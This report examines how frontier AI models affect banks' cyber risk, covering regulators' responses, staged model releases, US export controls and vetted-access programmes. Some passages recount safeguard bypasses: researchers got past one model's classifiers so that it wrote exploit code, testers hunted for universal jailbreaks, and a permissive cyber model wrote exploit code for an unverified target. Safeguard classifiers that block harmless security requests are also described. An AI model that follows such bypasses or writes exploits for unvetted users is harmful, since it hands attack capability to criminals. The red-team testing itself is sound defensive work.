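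Real banks are probably somewhere in the middle of the table. In the ECB's data, about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks began at an outside provider. Buch gave Parliament a figure of about 40% for the operational disruptions that banks report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Both figures include ordinary failures, so they don't measure how often attackers get in through a supplier, but they do show that banks depend heavily on companies they don't control.

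Moving everything away from large suppliers could make things worse. The ECB notes that large providers often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them, so they may find their own flaws sooner than a bank would. If moving to the same large supplier cut each bank's risk from 2% to 1%, the ten banks would suffer half as many breaches on average, but the chance of all ten being breached at once would rise from almost nothing to 1%. A bank considering only its own risk would make the move, but a regulator responsible for all ten might hesitate, or allow it only if the banks could operate without the supplier for a while.

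Several banks can also be breached around the same time without sharing a supplier, as the Korean attacks showed. An AI agent can try a method that worked at one bank on hundreds of others before the first bank warns them.

### How the authorities judge the threat

Financial authorities agree that frontier models make attacks faster and cheaper. They differ more in how alarmed they are and what they require from banks.

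Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, he warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the system (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He was especially worried that so many firms depend on a small number of companies.

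The IMF similarly warns that flaws in shared infrastructure could quickly multiply across institutions, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) emphasises the benefit to attackers. He calls frontier models a "game changer" because they reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires. He also expects them to help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents faster.

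The ESRB, which gives the starkest assessment, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe" in July, according to Newsbomb's *ΕΚΤ: Ζητά σχέδιο δράσης για την αντιμετώπιση κυβερνοεπιθέσεων μέσω ΑΙ*. The ESRB also says that no fully effective way to reduce the risk exists yet. Its three scenarios range from criminals wearing down trust in smaller banks to coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems. In the mildest, one bank fails and most others suffer only minor losses. The ESRB gives no probabilities for these scenarios, so a bank can use them to test its plans but not to calculate an expected loss. The ESRB will reassess the risk every quarter, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*.

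The Bank of England sounds calmer in its report of the same day. It expects frontier AI to improve defence as well as make attacks more sophisticated, and it pays more attention than most reports do to the disruption that frequent patching could cause.

These bodies' different jobs may explain some of the contrast. The ESRB's job is to warn about threats to the system as a whole, and it supervises no banks, while the Bank of England has to work with the banks it warns.

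| Authority | What it asks of banks |
|---|---|
| FSB | Fix flaws faster, prepare for several firms or a shared supplier to fail at once, and be able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines |
| Bank of England, with the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority | Plan for faster attacks, manage the risk from suppliers and open-source software, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that others report |
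| ECB | Submit a detailed action plan by 31 October 2026 |
| US Federal Reserve | Adopt AI responsibly, with sound governance and controls |

Only the ECB set a public deadline. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* quotes Bailey as calling the ECB's warning sensible but saying of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." He preferred to bring banks and supervisors together to share what they know about flaws. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued the same day for lighter oversight of lower-risk uses of AI. Her speech was mainly about banks adopting AI, so it is weak evidence of how seriously the Federal Reserve takes attacks.

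### The ECB's action plans and what followed

In Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the ECB gave the heads of the 110 banks it supervises directly almost four months to produce a plan. Each bank had to name the people responsible, set deadlines and provide the money. The ECB wanted the most urgent work to cover four areas:

- protecting systems that face the internet, including those that use other companies' software or open-source components
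- installing patches faster and in larger numbers
- watching more closely for intruders, with the help of AI where appropriate
- checking that suppliers can keep up with the faster pace

For the longer term, Buch asked banks to replace outdated technology and divide their networks so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. She told them to assume attackers will get past the outer defences. She also suggested exercises in which an attack moves very fast or a cloud supplier fails.

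Little of this is new, as Buch said in the letter. She asked banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 stress test. Starting there seems sensible, since the Korean attacks succeeded against firms that lacked basic protections. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

The deadline also applied to the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks*. It did not apply to smaller banks under national supervisors, though Mondaq expected those supervisors to make similar demands (*ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats*, 2026). The ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά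 τους*, but it can compare the plans and intervene where it finds gaps.

Three weeks after the deadline, the ECB's yearly review of banks found deficiencies in cybersecurity or technology at 92% of lenders and gave almost three-quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Days earlier, the ECB had described cybersecurity at euro-area banks as generally strong. Vesti's *ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ* attributes that judgement to an ECB analysis of AI and cyber risk, published as *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026).

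The two findings are hard to reconcile fully. Supervisors may hold banks to a much higher standard than other companies face, and deficiencies can range from an incomplete inventory to an unprotected server. Even so, poor scores at three-quarters of lenders suggest that "generally strong" describes the average bank better than it does the weakest banks, which attackers will find if they try every bank.

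By 1 December the ECB had not finished reviewing the plans. Buch told Parliament that it would share good practices with banks once it had, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة* reports. She also said that the requirements for good security had hardly changed, while attacks had become faster and more intense. It is too early to tell whether the exercise made any bank safer, and a written plan is poor evidence of that. Shorter patching times and fewer repeated findings in next year's review would be better evidence.

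The ECB was also preparing to ask the largest banks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to BNT's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*, which cites the Financial Times. A hurried move could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for a gradual one. In a survey of 85 EU banks, only 8% had a roadmap for the change. The staff who would do this work are often the ones who have to install patches faster, so the new demand could slow down patching.

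### Will defenders gain in the end?

The ESRB expects AI to help attackers more at first and defenders more in the long run. The argument for a long-run advantage to defenders is that fixes are permanent. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against any customer who has installed the patch.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose programmers add 50 serious flaws a year to a piece of software, and its maker finds and fixes a tenth of its flaws each year. The number of flaws will settle at 500, because the maker will then fix 50 a year, as many as programmers add. If AI lets the maker fix half of them each year, the number will fall towards 100. Even if programmers wrote code so much faster that they added twice as many flaws, the number would settle at 200.

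The fall takes time, though. In the version with 50 new flaws a year, about 200 would remain after two years, and attackers could search for them with similar tools. Better models will also find flaws that earlier ones missed, and Linklaters warns that each new generation may leave the previous round of testing incomplete. Some old banking software has nobody left to fix it, so its flaws will remain until the bank replaces it.

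The European Banking Authority found that some banks already use frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Cyprus Mail. But attackers may have the advantage for now because banks may face higher costs and tighter constraints than attackers do, according to Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, as reported in dpa-AFX's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a defender must protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Early access to a new model could offset some of the attackers' advantage by giving banks a head start.

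Small institutions may wait longest for the benefit. Much of the cost of security is fixed, including software licences, specialist staff and time spent dealing with regulators. If a decent programme costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.2% of income at a bank that earns $1 billion and 4% at one that earns $50 million. The smaller bank has fewer systems to protect, but the range of threats it faces doesn't shrink in proportion to its income. It may also struggle to hire anyone who can tell which of an AI tool's hundreds of warnings matter.

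Small banks also have less influence over their suppliers. A large bank can require faster patching in its contract or send its own staff to inspect the supplier, while a small one usually accepts the standard terms. Criminals may target small banks for this reason. In the ESRB's mildest scenario, they concentrate on small and medium-sized banks, and in South Korea the stolen money came from some of the smaller firms.

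Sharing the work would help. Aldasoro and colleagues argue for coordinated scanning of common software, and the ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes to cover frontier models. A small bank can also hand more of its systems to a large provider with better tools. That will often be the right choice for the bank, but it increases the number of banks that would be disrupted if the provider's systems failed.

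## Deciding who gets a new model, and when

Developers decide which banks get early access to a new model, and since June 2026 the US government has also had a large say.

### Five ways to release a model

The table runs from the narrowest release to the widest.

| Release | What the developer can take back | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Everything, unless someone steals the model | Defenders outside the company |
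| Selected partners | Any partner's access | Defenders outside the group |
| Strong safeguards, open to everyone | The whole model, or some of its abilities through tighter safeguards | Security staff whose harmless requests the safeguards block |
| Ordinary safeguards, open to everyone | The whole model, but perhaps only after attackers have used it | Organisations that patch slowly |
| Published weights | Nothing | Organisations that patch slowly, with no hope of a withdrawal |

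Widening access to a model is much easier than narrowing it. A developer can turn a partner programme into a public release in a day, but restricting the model later doesn't remove the exploits attackers wrote while it was public. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has reason to start with a small group of partners. However, defenders outside that group lose time while they wait, and another company may release a similar model in the meantime.

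A developer needs answers to four questions before it chooses:

- How much does the model add to what attackers can already use? The answer can change within weeks, as it did when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.
- How well did the safeguards hold up when skilled people tried to get past them? A model that refuses ordinary dangerous requests may still give way to someone who spends a week on it.
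- How quickly can defenders use a head start? Three extra months do little for a bank that takes six to install a patch.
- How fast can the developer withdraw access, and can it cut off only the people who worry it?

A good result on one release criterion can make up for a bad result on another. For example, weak safeguards do little harm on a model that gives attackers nothing new, but they are a good reason to keep the release small if the model has exceptional hacking skills.

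### The releases of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI used three of the five options during the year, and sometimes moved from one to another within days.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable) and existing partners (Mythos) |
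| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners known to the US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Everyone (Fable) and vetted partners (Mythos) |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone (Fable) and approved organisations (Mythos) |

### Project Glasswing

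Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and hoped eventually to offer equally capable models to all its users. Through the partner programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

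By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many supply software that other organisations depend on, and others work in fields such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

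Choosing partners this way also helps banks outside the programme, because they can install the patches that suppliers produce. Admitting one big supplier may therefore protect more banks than admitting several banks.

However, finding those 10,000 flaws didn't mean that anyone had fixed them. Anthropic said checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the slow part of the work. It also expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The head start would then end, whatever Anthropic did with its own model.

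### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its safeguard classifiers passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners without the hacking safeguards. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

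A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Now it described its own safeguards as "robust enough". It may have finished its tests in between, and it had chosen to block many harmless requests as a precaution. But a bank that had read the earlier statement and expected months of restricted access would have had seven days to adjust its plans.

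The tests were encouraging but could not rule out serious failures. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that allows a whole class of harmful tasks, and found none. If such discoveries come at a steady rate per hour of effort, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as three per 1,000 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spent three hours on the public model, they could find up to nine.

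The UK's AISI had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can catch the people looking for them, a more modest goal that the tests support.

Security companies disagreed about the release. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Andrew Rubin, chief executive of Illumio, argued that attackers would ignore usage limits and go straight for the underlying capability. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 expected Fable to become an everyday tool and wanted Anthropic to keep giving Mythos to vetted defenders. The split between the two versions gives McKee much of what he wanted. Whether it also meets Rubin's objection depends on how long the safeguards withstand motivated attackers.

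### The export controls of June

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order covered even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

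The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor bypass, partly because weaker models could do the same things. In its first response, reposted in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

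That warning is reasonable if no developer can build a model that resists every bypass. A rule that withdraws a model after any bypass, however small, would eventually withdraw all of them. But officials had to judge a report about a model that had been public for three days, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small. The company had also spent months describing the dangers of such models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Who pulls the plug*.

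Both sides could have been right, because a model can be very dangerous without safeguards even if a particular gap in them exposes little of that danger. Governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a gap was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with an extra classifier meant to block the reported bypass, but the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

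Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a German bank's security team. In practice American banks lost access too, because Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly but not selectively. A developer that already knows who its users are could cut off fewer of them in an emergency.

*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that the restrictions also pushed foreign banks to use more than one AI company, for fear of abruptly losing access again. Using several suppliers seems sensible for any bank that relies on a model to find flaws or write patches, wherever it is based.

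### How voluntary is the US framework?

On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. Federal agencies were to design classified tests of hacking ability and use them to decide which models the framework covers.

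Developers that take part also work with the government to choose the partners who get early access. The order gives no criteria for that choice, so a bank could wait months for a model without knowing whether the developer or the government was withholding it, or how to qualify.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Legal commentary in Just Security argues that it could not have created one, because that would have required either an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. But the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5, so it did not need a new licensing law.

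OpenAI felt the effect within two weeks, when it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes the partners as a handful of US organisations that the White House had approved, and reports that OpenAI had not originally planned to limit the release. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

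In October, Adam Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare. He makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the government determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. He thinks the controls on Anthropic's models were an implicit threat to every other developer.

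The timing fits that reading, although OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay without any threat. A true licensing requirement would also be harder to ignore. A developer can refuse a request and challenge any export controls in court, but it might have to keep its model off the market during the case. A company that expects a rival's release within weeks would lose much less by agreeing to wait twelve days.

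The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner's Lawfare article lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, bank supervisors outside the US may have to rely on American tests to judge how much a new model threatens their banks.

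In the Center for American Progress article, Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and says Congress may need to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also wants rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. RANE, a risk consultancy, is more worried that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

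### Later versions and limited outputs

In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 on terms between those of a partner programme and a public release. Business customers can use it to scan their own code, but they receive only a list of flaws with suggested fixes and cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. It is also working with security companies to build the model into products that many defenders already use.

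This could help smaller banks, which might never qualify for direct access. But Anthropic's scanner is for code that the customer owns, and small banks typically buy most of their software, so their suppliers would have to run the scan and fix what it found. The suggested fixes could also help an attacker who gets them before the bank installs them, so limiting what users receive reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

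Version 5.1 of both models followed on 1 September, with the same division between public and vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some Fable users could expect about 60% fewer interventions by the hacking safeguards in each session. The classifiers may have become better at recognising harmless requests, or Anthropic may have made them more permissive, which would also help attackers. To tell which, one would need to know the share of harmful requests blocked before and after the change.

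Anthropic released version 5.2 in November and again kept the public and vetted versions apart.

### Which banks got in first

JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named in April. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model by the middle of the month, and that US officials were encouraging banks to use it to find flaws. A source quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) said Bank of America had been part of Glasswing from the start.

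Officials outside the US were already worried that their countries' financial systems were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos. Representatives discussed this concern at an FSB meeting in April, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The concern applies to Australia as much as to Europe, though the public explanations for the delay are mostly about British and other European banks.

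Anthropic appears to have been willing to give British and other European banks access. Pip White, its head for the UK, Ireland and Northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get access, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. In late April, people familiar with the plans expected European banks to get the model within days or weeks, once Anthropic had checked that it could provide it securely.

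They were still waiting at the end of May. According to Reuters, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England told Bloomberg that Anthropic was willing to share the model but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". Payment Expert (2026) gives a similar account for EU banks, saying the US government stepped in on national security grounds after weeks of talks.

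In place of access, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the FSB on the threats Mythos posed to financial institutions. Briefings can help supervisors warn banks about widely used software, but they can't reveal mistakes in a bank's own code.

OpenAI's more open approach makes Anthropic's delay look less like a necessary precaution. OpenAI gave nine large British banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of its model for security work. FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* names Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide among them, and says that banks in Canada and Japan also got access. AISI had found that the OpenAI model and Anthropic's Mythos performed similarly. Bailey said he could not explain why the process differed between the two companies.

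British banks that had the OpenAI model but not Mythos probably lost less than the attention to Mythos suggested. They still lost something, because two models with the same test score can find different flaws, and a bank that can run both is more likely to catch each flaw.

Lifting export controls did not immediately close the gap in access. In an article carried by Euronext, a UK government adviser said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had obtained Mythos, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Large British lenders still had no date for receiving it. Anthropic said that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations outside the US and was working with the government to reach more of them.

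Bailey's August letter to the G20 also called for steps to support safe release "on a global basis" (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He argued that differences between countries' laws and defences could become a weakness, because an attack that starts in one country can spread to others.

The letter is a request and does not set out a system. The Financial Stability Board (2026) does not supervise AI developers and said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate. Governments could start with a modest agreement that sets common conditions for admitting systemically important banks from any member country and requires developers to give some notice before cutting them off. The US would have to give up some control over who gets American models, and the events of June suggest it would be reluctant.

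### What have the banks fixed?

The banks have said much more about having access than about the results. On earnings calls in April, David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, said his bank was using Mythos for defence, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said the model "shows a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed". American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* quotes executives from three banks with access, but none of them says how many flaws were found or repaired.

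Two months later, Congress was also asking for information. In a letter of 8 June released by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), the writer complained that the five American banks with access had not briefed the committee. Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 flaws doesn't separate the banks' results from those of technology companies and other partners.

Banks have good reason to keep the details private, because attackers could use a list of recent repairs to find flaws at banks that had not made them. But supervisors could collect the figures confidentially and publish totals: how many serious flaws the model found, how many the banks had fixed after 30 days, and how many their existing tools had missed. The last figure would come closest to measuring how much the model helps defenders.

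Early access may be worth less to a bank than the excitement about Mythos suggests. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told FinTech Global that he did not necessarily expect such tools to find things that people would never find. He thought their advantage was searching millions of lines of code thoroughly and doing weeks of work in minutes. They also raise false alarms, so someone has to check the results. A bank that already has many known flaws to patch may have more urgent needs than finding new ones faster.

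### Does a narrow release leave most defenders behind?

Rob Thomas, a senior executive at IBM, which was not a Glasswing partner, criticised Anthropic's restrictions two days after it announced them. He argued that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment", and that a few companies should not have a monopoly on understanding such systems. The Linux Foundation was a partner, but its head, Jim Zemlin, also wanted the best security tools to be "evenly distributed" and not reserved for organisations with the most money and staff.

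Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 do, the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion were just 0.1% of them. The first banks to get access were also among those best able to pay for security without it.

Supporters of a narrow release argue that a public release gives criminals and banks the model at the same time, and that criminals are likely to benefit first because patching is slow. Restricting access for a few months lets partners repair widely used software, and the patches then protect organisations that never had the model.

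A simple example shows when each side is right. Suppose a bank outside the partner group has 200 serious flaws. With the new model, it could steadily halve that number every three months. Without the model, its suppliers' patches alone would remove 60 flaws over the first three months. The table compares an immediate public release without effective safeguards with one that gives partners a three-month head start. It totals the bank's exposure over six months, counting one point per flaw for each month it is open to attackers with such a model.

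| Release | If attackers have no similar model | If attackers already have one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 675 | 675 |
| Partners first, everyone after three months | 315 | 825 |

If attackers have nothing similar, the head start cuts the excluded bank's exposure by more than half. If they already have a similar model, the bank is about a fifth worse off than it would be with immediate access. On these numbers, the bank should prefer the narrow release if it thinks the chance that attackers already have an equivalent model is below 71%.

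A partner bank would do even better, with 100 flaws left after three months compared with 140 at the excluded bank. A narrow release can therefore widen the gap between banks, as critics say, even when it makes all of them safer.

The example leaves out the safeguarded public version, an option Anthropic chose in June. If the safeguards work, attackers get less from the release and the exposure in the top row falls. Defenders get less too, because the classifiers that stop attackers from using the model to look for flaws also stop a bank's security team. Giving such teams an unrestricted version would avoid much of that loss, but only if the developer can tell them apart from attackers posing as security professionals.

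The case for a narrow release also weakens with time. In early April, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on AISI's tests, and giving the suppliers of shared software a short head start was probably worth making everyone else wait. Once OpenAI had a comparable model, restricting access did less to hold attackers back, and British banks without access lost time each month that they could have spent on repairs. Anthropic would probably have protected more banks by admitting them sooner, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm to others.

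## Checking users and granting access by tier

A less restricted model helps defenders only if attackers can't get it by posing as defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a trusted-access programme for security work, and both check roughly the same five things:

1. Who is the person? An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, so a stolen passport alone isn't enough.
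2. Does the organisation exist? A company gives details such as its legal name, address and registration number, which the developer can compare with official records.
3. Is the work authorised? The applicant describes the work and confirms that whoever is responsible for the systems has agreed to the tests.
4. Is the account secure? A stolen password should not be enough to open it.
5. Which staff may use it? The organisation's administrators switch access on for particular teams and leave it off for everyone else.

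Documents can settle the first two questions fairly well, but the third depends mostly on the applicant's word. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of a user asking to try out a known flaw on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, wrote the code. Nothing in the request showed who owned the address, so allowing it depended on checks OpenAI had made before the conversation began.

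Developers increasingly ask for phishing-resistant sign-in. Users can type a one-time code sent by text message into a fake website, but a physical security key works only with the real one. OpenAI can verify the make of an individual's key when the user registers it. When an organisation applies, Anthropic relies largely on its promise that it has the right controls in place.

### Anthropic's three tiers

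Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved users its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards against hacking. The program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, two of them for red teams. Red teams are staff or contractors who have permission to attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
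|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Handling incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised practice attacks and exploit development | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

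For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. A bank that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must also prove it has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. It gives the team's name, leader and size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Operators of critical infrastructure must also provide their listing in a sector registry.

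Outside testing firms can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic wants links it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

An applicant for Specialized Access must list the work it can't do with Red Team Access and show that it has permission to test critical systems. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, so a bank in Frankfurt may need American officials to support its plan to test European payment systems. It would be sensible to apply early, given the delays that British and EU banks had in getting Mythos.

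Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Some of these rules also affect legitimate work. For example, a bank that wants to test whether its website can withstand a flood of traffic will have to use another tool.

Until 15 December 2026, an organisation using Defense Access must have multifactor authentication and replace its API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) at least every seven days. From that date, it needs phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends having software prove its identity automatically and receive a credential that soon expires.

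The change is worth the trouble because a thief who steals a new key under the old rule has up to 168 hours to use it. An attack took about 15 hours in AISI's Zero Energy test, so the thief could run up to 11 attacks one after another, or many more in parallel.

Anthropic's instructions for the two higher tiers conflict. Applicants must confirm that they replace keys weekly, but the set-up guide for Anthropic's API console requires them to turn keys off. A bank should plan for the stricter rule. Both tiers also require company accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access also requires malware protection on those devices and single sign-on, which lets the employer control all staff logins in one place.

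### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In May, it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers, Blue and Red.

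Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, including finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack testing and advanced research, and includes models that OpenAI trained specially for hacking. Only organisations can now apply for Red. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how companies get access. A company fills in a form, the identity-checking firm Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then decides whether the company and its planned work are suitable. Red customers must use single sign-on. By default, software can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

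Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan and use a physical security key. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for the keys but later extended it to 1 October for existing users, according to its help page.

In August, OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. On those figures, giving the wrong person Blue looks almost harmless, but giving them Red looks very dangerous.

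However, the 2.0% understates what someone can do with Blue. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of a difficult exploit-building test. A model that refuses bluntly worded requests can still be very good at the work it accepts. The checks for Blue therefore matter too, though Red should have stricter ones.

OpenAI has also been more cautious with its newest models. According to its overview of Daybreak, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only Red customers get fewer refusals. Anthropic includes its newest model, Mythos 5.2, in all three of its tiers. The table compares the two programmes.

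| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday defence | Defense Access | Blue |
| Attack testing | Red Team Access | Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Tests of critical systems | Specialized Access | No separate tier |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only |
| Evidence from organisations | Registration details and a description of the work; for the higher tiers, proof of skill and authority | A business check, plus details of the organisation's security skills and planned work |
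| Prohibited uses | Six named categories, even with the owner's permission | Cyber abuse, including work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the owner agreed to |
| Account security | Phishing-resistant sign-in and no long-lived keys from 15 December | A physical key for individuals, single sign-on for Red |
| User limit | None, 75 or 25, depending on the tier | No fixed number in the onboarding guide |
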